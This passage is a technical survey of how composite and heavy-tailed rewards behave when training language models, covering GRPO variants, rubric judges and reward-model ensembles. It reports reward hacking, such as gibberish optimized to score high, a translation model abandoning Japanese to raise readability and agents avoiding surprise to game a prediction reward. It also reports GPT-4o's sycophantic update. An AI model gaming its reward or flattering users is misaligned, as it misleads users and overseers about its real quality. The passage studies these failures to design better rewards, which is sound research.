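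Zhou also used a language model as a judge, scoring each text by its average negative log-probability per token. The index ranged from −0.35 to 0.13, but the standard tail model fitted badly in every case, so these estimates are weak evidence. They also describe the tail of improbable text, whereas a developer who rewarded high log-probability would push towards probable text, where the reward cannot exceed zero.

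*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) reports heavy tails but uses the term differently. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a prompt's tail heavy if many answers score close to the maximum. Its tail estimates, from 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts, varied widely between prompts. This is good evidence that one prompt's scores can be a poor guide to another's, but it is no evidence of unbounded extremes.

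Ordinary samples can also miss very high scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that a top-ranked model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 family gave average scores of −3.4 to random tokens, 17.5 to reference answers by GPT-5, and 43.8 to gibberish optimized to score well. A high score alone does not make a tail heavy, because that also depends on how likely the starting model is to write the text. But the result shows that a normal-looking sample is a poor guide to the scores an optimizer can reach.

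Training can change the tail as well. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavier artificially by raising the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the order of the answers, so best-of-n on that score alone would choose the same ones, but it makes extreme scores count for far more in training. Under a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Training thus produced the kind of failure that the existence theorem allows. A penalty based on Rényi divergence prevented the collapse, since it grows faster than KL when a few answers become many times more probable.

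In a second experiment, they left the scores unaltered and trained a model to exploit a reward model's weak spots. Under the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier right tail than a normal distribution. This is a weaker finding than a power-law tail would be, but it means a tail measured before training may not describe the scores during training.

### Failure with light tails

Best-of-n can also favour bad answers when every tail is light. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) used six recent reward models to score answers to mathematics and coding problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had a larger variance. Extreme-value distributions fitted the tested scores reasonably well, but that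 family includes both light and heavy tails.

If both groups have normal scores, the best of n draws from a group with mean μ and standard deviation σ scores about μ + σ√(2 log n). The mean matters most at small n and the standard deviation at large n. Incorrect answers catch up at about

n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. If correct answers lead by one point on average and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at roughly 260 draws. Beyond that, more sampling lowers accuracy, which eventually approaches zero. On the real scores, accuracy fell with more draws in some settings and kept improving or levelled off in others. This is the dependence problem in practice, since the spread of the error differs between good answers and bad ones.

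### What a composite inherits

If one of several independent components is heavy-tailed, their sum is also heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues' construction applies to it. As the KL divergence of the constructed models shrinks, the averages of the light-tailed components return to their starting values, so the entire gain comes from the heavy-tailed component.

A small weight only delays this. If a component exceeds x with probability x⁻³, a weight of 0.1 makes its weighted score a thousand times less likely to exceed any high level, but that score still has a power-law tail with the same exponent.

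A pass/fail criterion can't have a heavy tail, because it can add only zero or its full weight. For any reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in the mean to √(KL/2). With 0.0003 nats, the mean can rise by at most about 0.012, whereas the power-law reward in the table gained more than ten points for the same divergence. The limit applies to the fraction of a rubric's criteria that are passed and to the pass rate of each criterion. If one criterion dominates a rubric, the cause must be something other than a heavy tail, such as a larger share of the points or a criterion that is easy to satisfy.

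Developers can bound other components by clipping them, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new error when the true goal is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same penalty for any loss beyond the limit, so it has no incentive to keep such a loss from growing.

Many composites mix bounded and unbounded components. If a developer adds one reward-model score to ten criteria worth one point each, the criteria can raise the total by at most ten points. Any further rise must come from the reward model, even if its scores are normally distributed.

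## Can a component dominate through its scale or weight alone?

A component can dominate a composite reward just by varying more than the others, even when every component is normally distributed.

Suppose a developer adds two independent rewards whose standard deviations across a model's answers to a prompt are 10 and 1. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(10² + 1²), or about 10.05. Each reward's correlation with the sum is its standard deviation divided by 10.05, which gives 0.995 for the first reward and 0.10 for the second.

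If both rewards are normally distributed, the sum ranks a random pair of answers in the same order as the wide reward 97% of the time. It matches the narrow reward's order 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Choosing the answer with the highest sum from 100 draws gains about 25 points on the wide reward and a quarter of a point on the narrow one.

A weight multiplies a component's standard deviation, so weight and scale have the same effect. If a developer considers the narrow reward three times as important and triples its weight, its correlation with the sum rises only to 0.29. The narrow reward would need a weight of ten to have equal influence.

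Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give the formula for components that may depend on each other. If component i has standard deviation σᵢ and the total has standard deviation σ, the correlation between them is

(σᵢ² + the sum of component i's covariances with the other components) / (σᵢ · σ).

The narrow reward's correlation with the sum can be negative. If its correlation with the wide reward is −0.2, its correlation with the sum is −0.10. Optimizing the sum then tends to push the narrow reward down, even though its weight is positive.

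Ichihara and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained small language models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. The other two models also gained readability and lost accuracy, but the judge preferred their translations to their untrained versions' 53% and 66% of the time. Whether domination does harm therefore depends on how far the model can exploit the dominant component.

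### How GRPO turns rewards into advantages

The translation models learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes the procedure. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in DeepSeek's case. The developer scores every answer and computes its advantage:

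advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, and the change grows with the size of the advantage. When the reward has several components, developers usually add them up, then apply the formula to the totals.

Suppose a model writes four answers and earns one point for a correct answer and one for the required format. One answer fails both tests, one is correct but badly formatted, one is well formatted but wrong, and one passes both. The totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Subtracting the mean of 1 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.82 gives advantages of −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22. Training therefore treats the correct but badly formatted answer the same as the well-formatted but wrong one.

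Adding the reward components together hides which of them an answer passed. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on image captioning, proves that the same happens with continuous rewards. If the rest of the group stays fixed, an answer's advantage depends only on its total reward. This is fine if the developer is indifferent between answers with equal totals, but few developers choose their weights carefully enough for that to be true.

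Dividing by the standard deviation then hides how large the differences were. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, illustrates this with groups of two answers and two pass/fail rewards. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. An answer that beats the other on both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that beats it on a single reward.

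The division does not cause the wide reward's dominance, though. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, write each component as its mean plus σᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which the answer differs from the mean. Subtracting the group mean removes all the constants and leaves

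σ₁z₁ + … + σ_K z_K.

Each component's standard deviation acts as a hidden weight. Dividing the combined reward by one number for the whole group rescales every advantage but doesn't change each component's share of it.

### When the main component stops varying

The division matters more when a group's answers all earn the same score on the main component. Suppose every answer in a group is wrong, and the only other component is a small reward with coefficient λ, so that an answer's total is a constant plus λs. The advantage is then

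λ(s − mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s).

The λ cancels, so totals of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 produce the same advantages as totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A component that the developer meant to have only a slight effect therefore determines the whole update.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this on language-model agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents complete tasks such as moving objects. An agent earned 10 points for success and a small reward for predicting what it would observe next. Early in training, most attempts fail, so many groups of attempts contain only failures. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for the prediction reward. The largest advantages were similar in all three cases, between 7 and 9, and all three agents ended with success rates of 1% or less. They had learned to stay in situations where nothing surprising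 happened, so that their predictions were nearly always right.

When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agent did as well as one trained without the prediction reward. This is strong evidence that the division caused the collapse. The cancellation happens only when the small reward varies much more than any other remaining component, such as a penalty for invalid actions.

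In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a similar explanation for a collapse in mathematical reasoning. They gave correct answers a bonus for brevity and wrong answers a length-dependent penalty with a weight of just 0.01. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. This is much weaker evidence than Wang's. One of two runs without the penalty on wrong answers also collapsed. In addition, the penalty formula as printed takes more from short wrong answers than from long ones, but the explanation requires the opposite.

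### Normalizing each component before adding

GDPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, normalizes the components before adding them instead of after. It subtracts each component's group mean and divides by that component's group standard deviation, then adds the results, with weights if the developer wants them. Finally, it rescales the sums across the whole training batch so that using more components does not make the updates larger. Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the same normalization of components four months earlier, without the batch step.

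Once each component is normalized, its raw scale no longer matters. If K components are uncorrelated and equally weighted, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the sum. For the wide and narrow rewards, that is 0.71 each instead of 0.995 and 0.10. In the translation experiment, normalizing each component left Llama's readability at 0.69 and its accuracy at 0.66, both slightly above their starting values. The separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's in 68.8% of comparisons.

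Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, where a model chooses a function and fills in its arguments. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage was 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in correct formatting.

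They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The smaller model then produced no correctly formatted outputs on the test, although its accuracy was close to that of ordinary GRPO. The same mechanism could explain both this result and Wang's, which looks like the opposite. The division strengthens a minor component in groups where the main component is tied. This helps if the minor component is a skill the model needs to learn, such as formatting, but does harm if the model can raise that component without doing anything useful.

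GDPO does not recover all the information that summing loses. The paper gives the example of three answers that all have a total of 1, where the first two pass only one test and the third passes only the other. With equal weights, GDPO would give all three the same advantage, although the paper says their advantages would differ. Whenever two components add up to a constant, one falls by as much as the other rises, so their normalized scores cancel. GDPO can separate answers with equal totals in other groups. For example, if one answer out of four passes a hard test and two others pass an easier one, the answer that passed the hard test gets a larger advantage than those two.

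Normalization also does not stop a model from raising the easiest component first. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. Correctness later recovered better under GDPO. On problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model scored 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO, compared with 29.8% before training. GDPO therefore shortened its answers with almost no loss of accuracy.

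With a larger model, cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had almost no effect on how often answers exceeded the length limit. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than changing its weight. It raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

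### When equal influence is the wrong goal

Equalizing the components' spreads also amplifies unimportant differences. Suppose 15 of 16 answers have the right format. After normalization, the answer that fails the format test scores 4 points lower on that component than the others. For a test that half the answers pass, the gap is about 1.9 points. Bai and colleagues found that GDPO often concentrated much of a group's total advantage on one answer in this way. They also note that GDPO counts the same information twice when components are correlated.

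A small spread can also consist mostly of noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a reward-model score as true quality plus noise. If the answers in a group are almost equally good, most of the spread is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies it to the same scale as real differences in quality. In training with a reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and variety of the answers. The argument concerns a single reward, but GDPO performs the same division on every component.

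*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from training runs, reports four failed attempts with GDPO and variants of it. Plain GDPO with five components did worse than a baseline in which the other rewards counted only if the answer was correct. The book's explanation is that giving every component equal standing diluted the signal from correctness. The evidence is thin because the account is a summary of run logs and at least one of the other three attempts also had engineering faults. But the explanation is plausible, because if the five equally weighted components are uncorrelated, correctness supplies only a fifth of the variance of the sum, even when the other four are minor.

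### CorrGRPO

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, instead leave the sum unchanged. They start from the fact that the variance of a total is the sum of all its components' variances and covariances, so a component with a large scale can dominate the standard deviation by which GRPO divides.

Their example has four answers and three rewards. The first two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and the third is only weakly related to them. But the third reward has a variance of 14.17, which is 91% of the sum of all the variances and covariances (15.55).

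CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which doesn't depend on the components' scales. Each component that varies adds 1 to the sum, and each pair adds twice its correlation. In the example the sum is 5.39, so CorrGRPO divides the scores by √5.39, or 2.32, while GRPO divides them by √15.55, or 3.94. This makes every advantage in the group 1.7 times as large as under GRPO.

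CorrGRPO does not stop one reward from dominating within a group. The third reward's correlation with the total is 0.98 under both GRPO and CorrGRPO, while the other two rewards' correlations are each about 0.31. Hu and colleagues state in an appendix that, for each group, CorrGRPO pushes the model in the same direction as GRPO and changes only the size of the push. Because that size differs from group to group, CorrGRPO changes which prompts influence training most.

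The new denominator keeps small differences small. If only one minor component varies in a group, CorrGRPO divides by 1, so a reward with a tiny coefficient has a tiny effect.

| Method | A component's influence within a group | Update when only a minor component varies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | weight × standard deviation | full size |
| GRPO without the division | weight × standard deviation | small |
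| GDPO | weight | in proportion to the weight |
| CorrGRPO | weight × standard deviation | small |

Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards, including successful execution, passing all tests and speed. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had an average pass rate over four benchmarks of 51.5% with CorrGRPO, 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. CorrGRPO had the highest average at every size, though not the highest score on every benchmark.

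CorrGRPO's gains probably do not come mainly from correcting scale. In another experiment, agents earned one point for completing a user's task and one for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. The two rewards had the same range and weight, yet CorrGRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter model's combined score from 60.1% to 89.6%. The main experiments compare CorrGRPO with GRPO and, for coding, with GDPO, so they do not show how much of the improvement would come from dropping GRPO's division alone.

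### Unequal gains among rubric criteria

Criteria with equal weights in a rubric can still have very different influence, because judges score some criteria more decisively than others. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score, calculated as the log-probability of answering "yes, the criterion is met" minus the log-probability of answering "no".

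Fan and colleagues define a criterion's gain as its average score on answers that meet it minus its average score on answers that do not. With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, the average gain on the PointRubric dataset was 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. In an equally weighted average, meeting a criterion with a gain of 30 raises the reward three times as much as meeting one with a gain of 10. They call this reward gain imbalance.

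Suppose one answer meets more criteria than another and so ought to rank higher. Its lead in reward splits exactly into three parts:

lead = base signal + imbalance + residual.

The base signal is the lead the better answer would have if every criterion had the average gain, so it depends only on how many more criteria that answer meets. The imbalance term compares the gains of the criteria that only the better answer meets with those of the criteria that only the worse answer meets. The residual is the difference in judge noise between the two answers, where noise is how far the judge's scores stray from its typical scores for a met or unmet criterion.

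For example, suppose the better answer meets two criteria with gains of 10 each, and the worse answer meets only a third criterion, with a gain of 40. The average gain is 20. Before dividing by the number of criteria, the base signal is 20 and the imbalance is −40, for a total of −20, so the worse answer ranks first even if the judge makes no errors.

On PointRubric, the raw scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer, but only 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling every criterion so that all the gains were equal, using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups in which every pair was in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on PointRubric and from 14.9% to 12.4% on a second dataset, RubricHub-6.

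Rescaling the components to equal gain removes the imbalance term but enlarges the residual. Suppose a judge's scores for met and unmet differ by 20 points on a clear criterion and by 4 points on a vague one, with 4 points of noise on each. Rescaling both gains to 1 leaves noise of 0.2 on the clear criterion and 1 on the vague one. The vague criterion now counts as much as the clear one, although its noise is as large as its signal. Before rescaling, its smaller gain limited the effect of its unreliable scores on the combined reward.

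Whether equalizing helps therefore depends on which components are noisy. In a toy problem, Ichihara and colleagues gave three rewards nearly the same underlying signal and noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The reward with the widest spread was thus also the noisiest, and normalizing each reward made learning faster. With the rubric judge, the criteria with small gains tended to be the noisy ones after rescaling, and equalizing made the ranking worse.

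Fan and colleagues propose limiting extreme scores instead, with a rule they call dual-center clipping. It works separately on each prompt and needs no labels:

1. Pool the scores of all the answers on all the criteria, and sort them.
2. Split the sorted list into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimizes the total distance of the scores from the median of their own cluster.
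3. Raise any score below the low median to that median, and lower any score above the high median to that one.
4. Average the resulting scores for each answer.

For example, two answers might be scored on three criteria. Answer A meets the first two and scores 10, 8 and −9. Answer B meets only the third and scores −10, −12 and 34. B has the higher total, 12 to 9, because of one very confident verdict, the 34. The low scores (−12, −10 and −9) have a median of −10, and the high scores (8, 10 and 34) have a median of 10. Clipping every score to the range between these medians leaves A's total at 9 but lowers B's to −10.

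Clipping preserves the differences between scores that fall between the two medians, whereas counting passes and fails creates many ties. With Mistral-7B as the judge, clipping got 77.2% of PointRubric groups entirely right, compared with 75.3% for raw scores and 31.4% for counting. With the stronger judge Qwen3.6-27B, clipping improved on raw scores by 0.5 points on PointRubric and 5.1 on RubricHub-6, but did 0.6 points worse on a held-out part of PointRubric.

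The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, and a separately trained model graded the results on a scale from 10 to 100. The untrained model scored 43.3. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.8, and training on clipped scores raised it to 52.2, averaged over three runs each. Clipping limits each criterion's influence, but a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another.

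### Deployed models

The best-known case from a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI initially attributed this behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

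OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and adjusted memory and the freshness of the training data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had kept the model from flattering users too much. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

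A component's influence on a summed reward depends on the other components as well as its own weight. If a developer adds an independent component with the same spread as the existing reward, the old reward's correlation with the total falls from 1 to 0.71, even though its weight is unchanged. If the new component instead rewards something that the old one penalizes, this correlation falls further.

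But the account does not establish that this happened. OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no weights, no measurements of how much each reward varied and no results from training without the new reward. The memory and data changes arrived in the same update, and OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. Retraining the model with only the thumbs reward removed would be a much better test. The account is better evidence that OpenAI's tests missed the problem, because a company has little reason to invent such a failure. The automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

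*DeepSeek-R1* describes a final training stage of 1,700 steps that used rewards from a model of human preferences only in the last 400. The paper explains that more steps with this reward may lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the reward's flaws. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models and checked answers with fixed rules.

DeepSeek's limit on training steps with the preference reward is direct evidence that its developers thought the reward was too fragile to use throughout training. It is weaker evidence that the preference reward would have outweighed the others in a sum. DeepSeek applied the preference reward to general prompts and the accuracy reward to reasoning prompts, so the two did not compete over the same answer. A preference reward can also fail when it is the only reward, and limiting training steps guards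 against that too.

The Chinese company Meituan combined a rubric, a reward model and a length reward on writing prompts when training its model LongCat-Flash. Bai and colleagues at Meituan found that rewards for the same task were noticeably correlated during training. They replaced GDPO's normalization with one that limits the effect of outliers, then transformed the components to remove most of their correlation before adding them. They report better writing and instruction following, with reasoning and coding roughly on a par with other methods. This is good evidence that unequal scales and overlapping rewards occur in the training of a production model, not only in small experiments. It is weaker evidence that their fix is the best one, because they evaluated their own method.

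## What do the mean, the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each do to an overrated answer?

If the members of an ensemble give an answer different scores on a common scale, at least one of them is wrong. The mean does not use this disagreement. Other rules use it to prevent one member's mistake from ranking a poor answer first, but they work only if some members score the answer correctly.

### Five rules and three answers

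Write r₁, …, r_K for the members' scores on one answer, m for their mean, and v for their variance, which is the average of (rᵢ − m)². The common rules are:

- mean: m
- median: the middle score
- minimum: the lowest score
- standard-deviation penalty: m − k√v
- variance penalty: m − λv

Coste and colleagues used the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also considered the median and the mean minus one standard deviation. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes both the variance and standard deviation penalties, for ensembles and for single reward models that estimate their own uncertainty.

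The constants k and λ set the strength of the penalty. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the mean and standard deviation by ten but the variance by a hundred, so the developer would have to divide λ by ten to keep the same ranking. Coste and colleagues found that λ = 0.5 worked best for best-of-n, but that value is specific to their reward models.

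Suppose a poor answer deserves a score of 1 and a good answer deserves 11. The table shows how each rule combines the scores of five members in three cases: a poor answer that one member overrates, a good answer that one member underrates, and a poor answer that all five overrate.

| Rule | Poor, one overrates (1, 1, 1, 1, 11) | Good, one underrates (11, 11, 11, 11, 1) | Poor, all overrate (11, 11, 11, 11, 11) |
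|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Median | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Mean − standard deviation | −1 | 5 | 11 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −5 | 1 | 11 |

Under the mean rule, one member's error of 10 adds 2 points to the score, and larger errors add proportionally more, with no upper limit. If a search found a poor answer that one member overrated by 100, its mean would be 21, and it would beat any answer that all five members correctly scored 11.

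The minimum can't exceed the true quality as long as at least one member does not overrate the answer. A high minimum then guarantees that the answer is good, but a low minimum is only weak evidence that it is bad, because one low score is enough to produce it. The good answer with one low score gets a minimum of 1, so it would lose to a mediocre answer that every member scored 2.

The median correctly scores both answers that have a single mistaken member, and it can tolerate two mistaken members out of five in either direction. The minimum can tolerate four members that overrate an answer, but a single member that underrates it is enough to give that answer a low score.

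Both answers with one mistaken member have a variance of 16, because variance depends on the size of the disagreement and not its direction. The variance penalty therefore lowers each score by 8 points, and the good answer still leads the poor one by 6 points, as it does under the mean rule.

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all fail when every member overrates a poor answer. The minimum and the variance penalty can do even worse than the mean, because they lower the good answer's score when just one member rates it low. The poor answer beats the good one by 2 points under the mean and by 10 under either of the other two rules.

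### Why no rule can detect a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u of its own. Averaging leaves c in full. But if the parts are independent and the members' own parts have equal variance, the disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores, is on average

(1 − 1/K) · Var(u),

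which does not contain c at all. An ensemble can therefore agree closely and be badly wrong, or disagree a lot and have an accurate mean.

No formula that uses only the members' scores can detect an error they all share. Suppose all five members score an answer 11. Its true quality may be 11, with no errors, or 1, with every member overrating it by 10. The scores are the same in both cases, so nothing calculated from them can distinguish the two. Afrin and Shihab prove this for shared errors in general, and conclude that detecting one requires either an outside measurement of quality or further assumptions. How often members make the same mistake is a separate empirical question.

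### Why the scores need a common scale

Training a reward model on comparisons does not fix the zero point of its scores, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. Two ensemble members can therefore have identical preferences but give very different scores.

These offsets do not affect the mean rule's choice among answers to one prompt, because every answer's mean moves by the same amount, but they can change the minimum rule's choice. Suppose one member scores two answers 3 and 4, and another scores them 14 and 11. The minimums are 3 and 4, so the second answer wins, and the second member's scores have no effect. If the second member's scores for this prompt are all ten points too high, its corrected scores are 4 and 1. The minimums are then 3 and 1, and the first answer wins. Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and the minimum meaningless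 when members have different constants.

Offsets distort the variance penalty too. If one member's scores are generally high on a prompt, the penalty is largest for the answers it scores furthest above the other members.

Measured offsets can be large. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten scoring layers on one shared language model and had them score pairs of a better and a worse answer. On reasoning prompts, the variance of the ten scores for the better answer averaged 4.71. The variance of the ten score differences, in which any offset cancels, averaged 0.09. On chat prompts, these averages were 4.22 and 2.37.

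If the disagreement about each answer were independent, the differences would have twice the variance of the single scores. Relative to that baseline, only about 1% of the disagreement was specific to an answer on reasoning prompts, and about 28% on chat prompts. A penalty computed from these raw scores would mostly measure offsets. The proportions may differ for ensembles whose members do not share a network.

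Eisenstein and colleagues remove the ambiguity during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair of answers. This pulls the scores for every prompt towards an average of zero. Afrin and Shihab rescale each judge using an average and a spread from separate calibration data, but they warn that a single correction for all prompts can leave offsets on individual prompts. A developer who has several answers to the same prompt can also subtract each member's average score over those answers.

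### How often each rule overrates an answer

We now assume that the scores are on a common scale and that each of five members independently overrates an answer by more than t with probability t⁻ᵃ.

Under the mean rule, a large error usually comes from a single big jump, and its probability is about 5^(1−a) · t⁻ᵃ.

The median exceeds t only if at least three of the five members do. There are ten ways to choose three members, and all three exceed t with probability t⁻³ᵃ, so the median exceeds t with probability about 10 · t⁻³ᵃ. The minimum exceeds t only if all five members do, which has probability t⁻⁵ᵃ.

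In *On tail behaviour of k-th upper order statistics*, Ravi and Manohar (2015) give the exact distribution of the k-th largest of n independent values and prove a general version of this pattern. As n grows, the suitably rescaled k-th largest value has a power-law tail with exponent ka. For five values, the median is the case k = 3 and the minimum is the case k = 5.

The table gives the probabilities for a = 3 and t = 10, where a single member overrates one answer in 1,000 by that much.

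| Rule | Probability of overrating by more than t | Independent errors | Fully shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5^(1−a) · t⁻ᵃ | 4 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Median | 10 · t⁻³ᵃ | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Minimum | t⁻⁵ᵃ | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 1,000 |

The penalties also prevent a jump in one member's score from raising the combined score. If some members overrate an answer by the same large amount and the rest are right, the mean minus one standard deviation rises only if those members are a majority. The variance penalty is stricter. When the errors are very large, it outweighs the gain in the mean unless all five members overrate the answer by nearly the same amount.

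These advantages over the mean depend on heavy tails. If the errors are standard normal, the mean of five members overrates an answer by more than 3 about once in 100 billion answers, and the median does so about once in 40 million. The minimum's lower average doesn't matter, because it lowers every answer's score alike, but the minimum is also noisier. Its standard deviation is 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the median and 0.45 for the mean. The mean is therefore the better choice when the errors are independent and normal.

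Even when tails are heavy, the minimum has the drawback that it underrates answers more often than a single member does. If each member also underrates one answer in 1,000 by more than 10, the minimum underrates about one in 200 by that much. This may do little harm in a search over thousands of draws, because other good answers remain, but it does more harm when good answers are rare.

### One formula for three rules

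Developers mostly chose among these rules by trial and error. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single formula.

They treat an answer's reward r as uncertain, with a probability distribution p that the members' scores represent. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q in order to make the expected reward low, but has to pay β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic score is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

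minimum over Q of { average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β). This is the formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty with the sign of the reward reversed, so it shifts probability towards low rewards. Putting this choice back into the expression gives

pessimistic score = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p. For an ensemble, that is the average over the members.

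A large β heavily penalizes changes to the distribution, so the adversary barely changes it. Then exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the pessimistic score approaches the mean.

When β is small, the lowest score's exponential dominates the average, so the pessimistic score approaches the minimum. For K members, the pessimistic score always lies between the minimum and the minimum plus β · log K. With five members and β = 1, four high scores can therefore raise it at most 1.6 points above the fifth member's score.

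If r has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the penalty is only the start of a series. The next term is the average of (r − μ)³ divided by 6β², and it adds to the score when the distribution has a long upper tail.

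The table compares the full formula with the variance penalty on the two answers that divided the members.

| β | Poor, one overrates: full formula | Poor, one overrates: variance penalty | Good, one underrates: full formula | Good, one underrates: variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 8.92 | 8.92 |
| 10 | 2.35 | 2.20 | 8.05 | 8.20 |
| 1 | 1.22 | −5 | 2.61 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | −77 | 1.16 | −71 |

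The two agree when β is well above the members' standard deviation, which is 4 here. At β = 1 they differ by more than six points on the poor answer.

The derivation also suggests a value for λ. Reinforcement learning already has a KL coefficient β, and Hahami and colleagues use the same coefficient for the adversary, so there is no extra constant to tune. They concede that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. Setting them equal can produce an extreme λ. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their reinforcement learning runs, which would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the value that worked best for them in best-of-n.

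### When the penalty falls below every member's score

With the variance penalty, the poor answer that one member overrates gets a score of −5, although no member scores it below 1. It would lose to an answer that all five members scored −4, even though every member scores the overrated answer higher.

The cause is that the penalty grows with the square of the disagreement, while the mean grows only in proportion to it. Suppose four members score an answer 1 and the fifth scores it 1 + d. With λ = 0.5, the penalized score is

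1 + 0.2d − 0.08d².

The combined score rises until d = 1.25, then falls, and is below 1 when d exceeds 2.5. In general, raising a member's score lowers the combined score if that member's score is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean.

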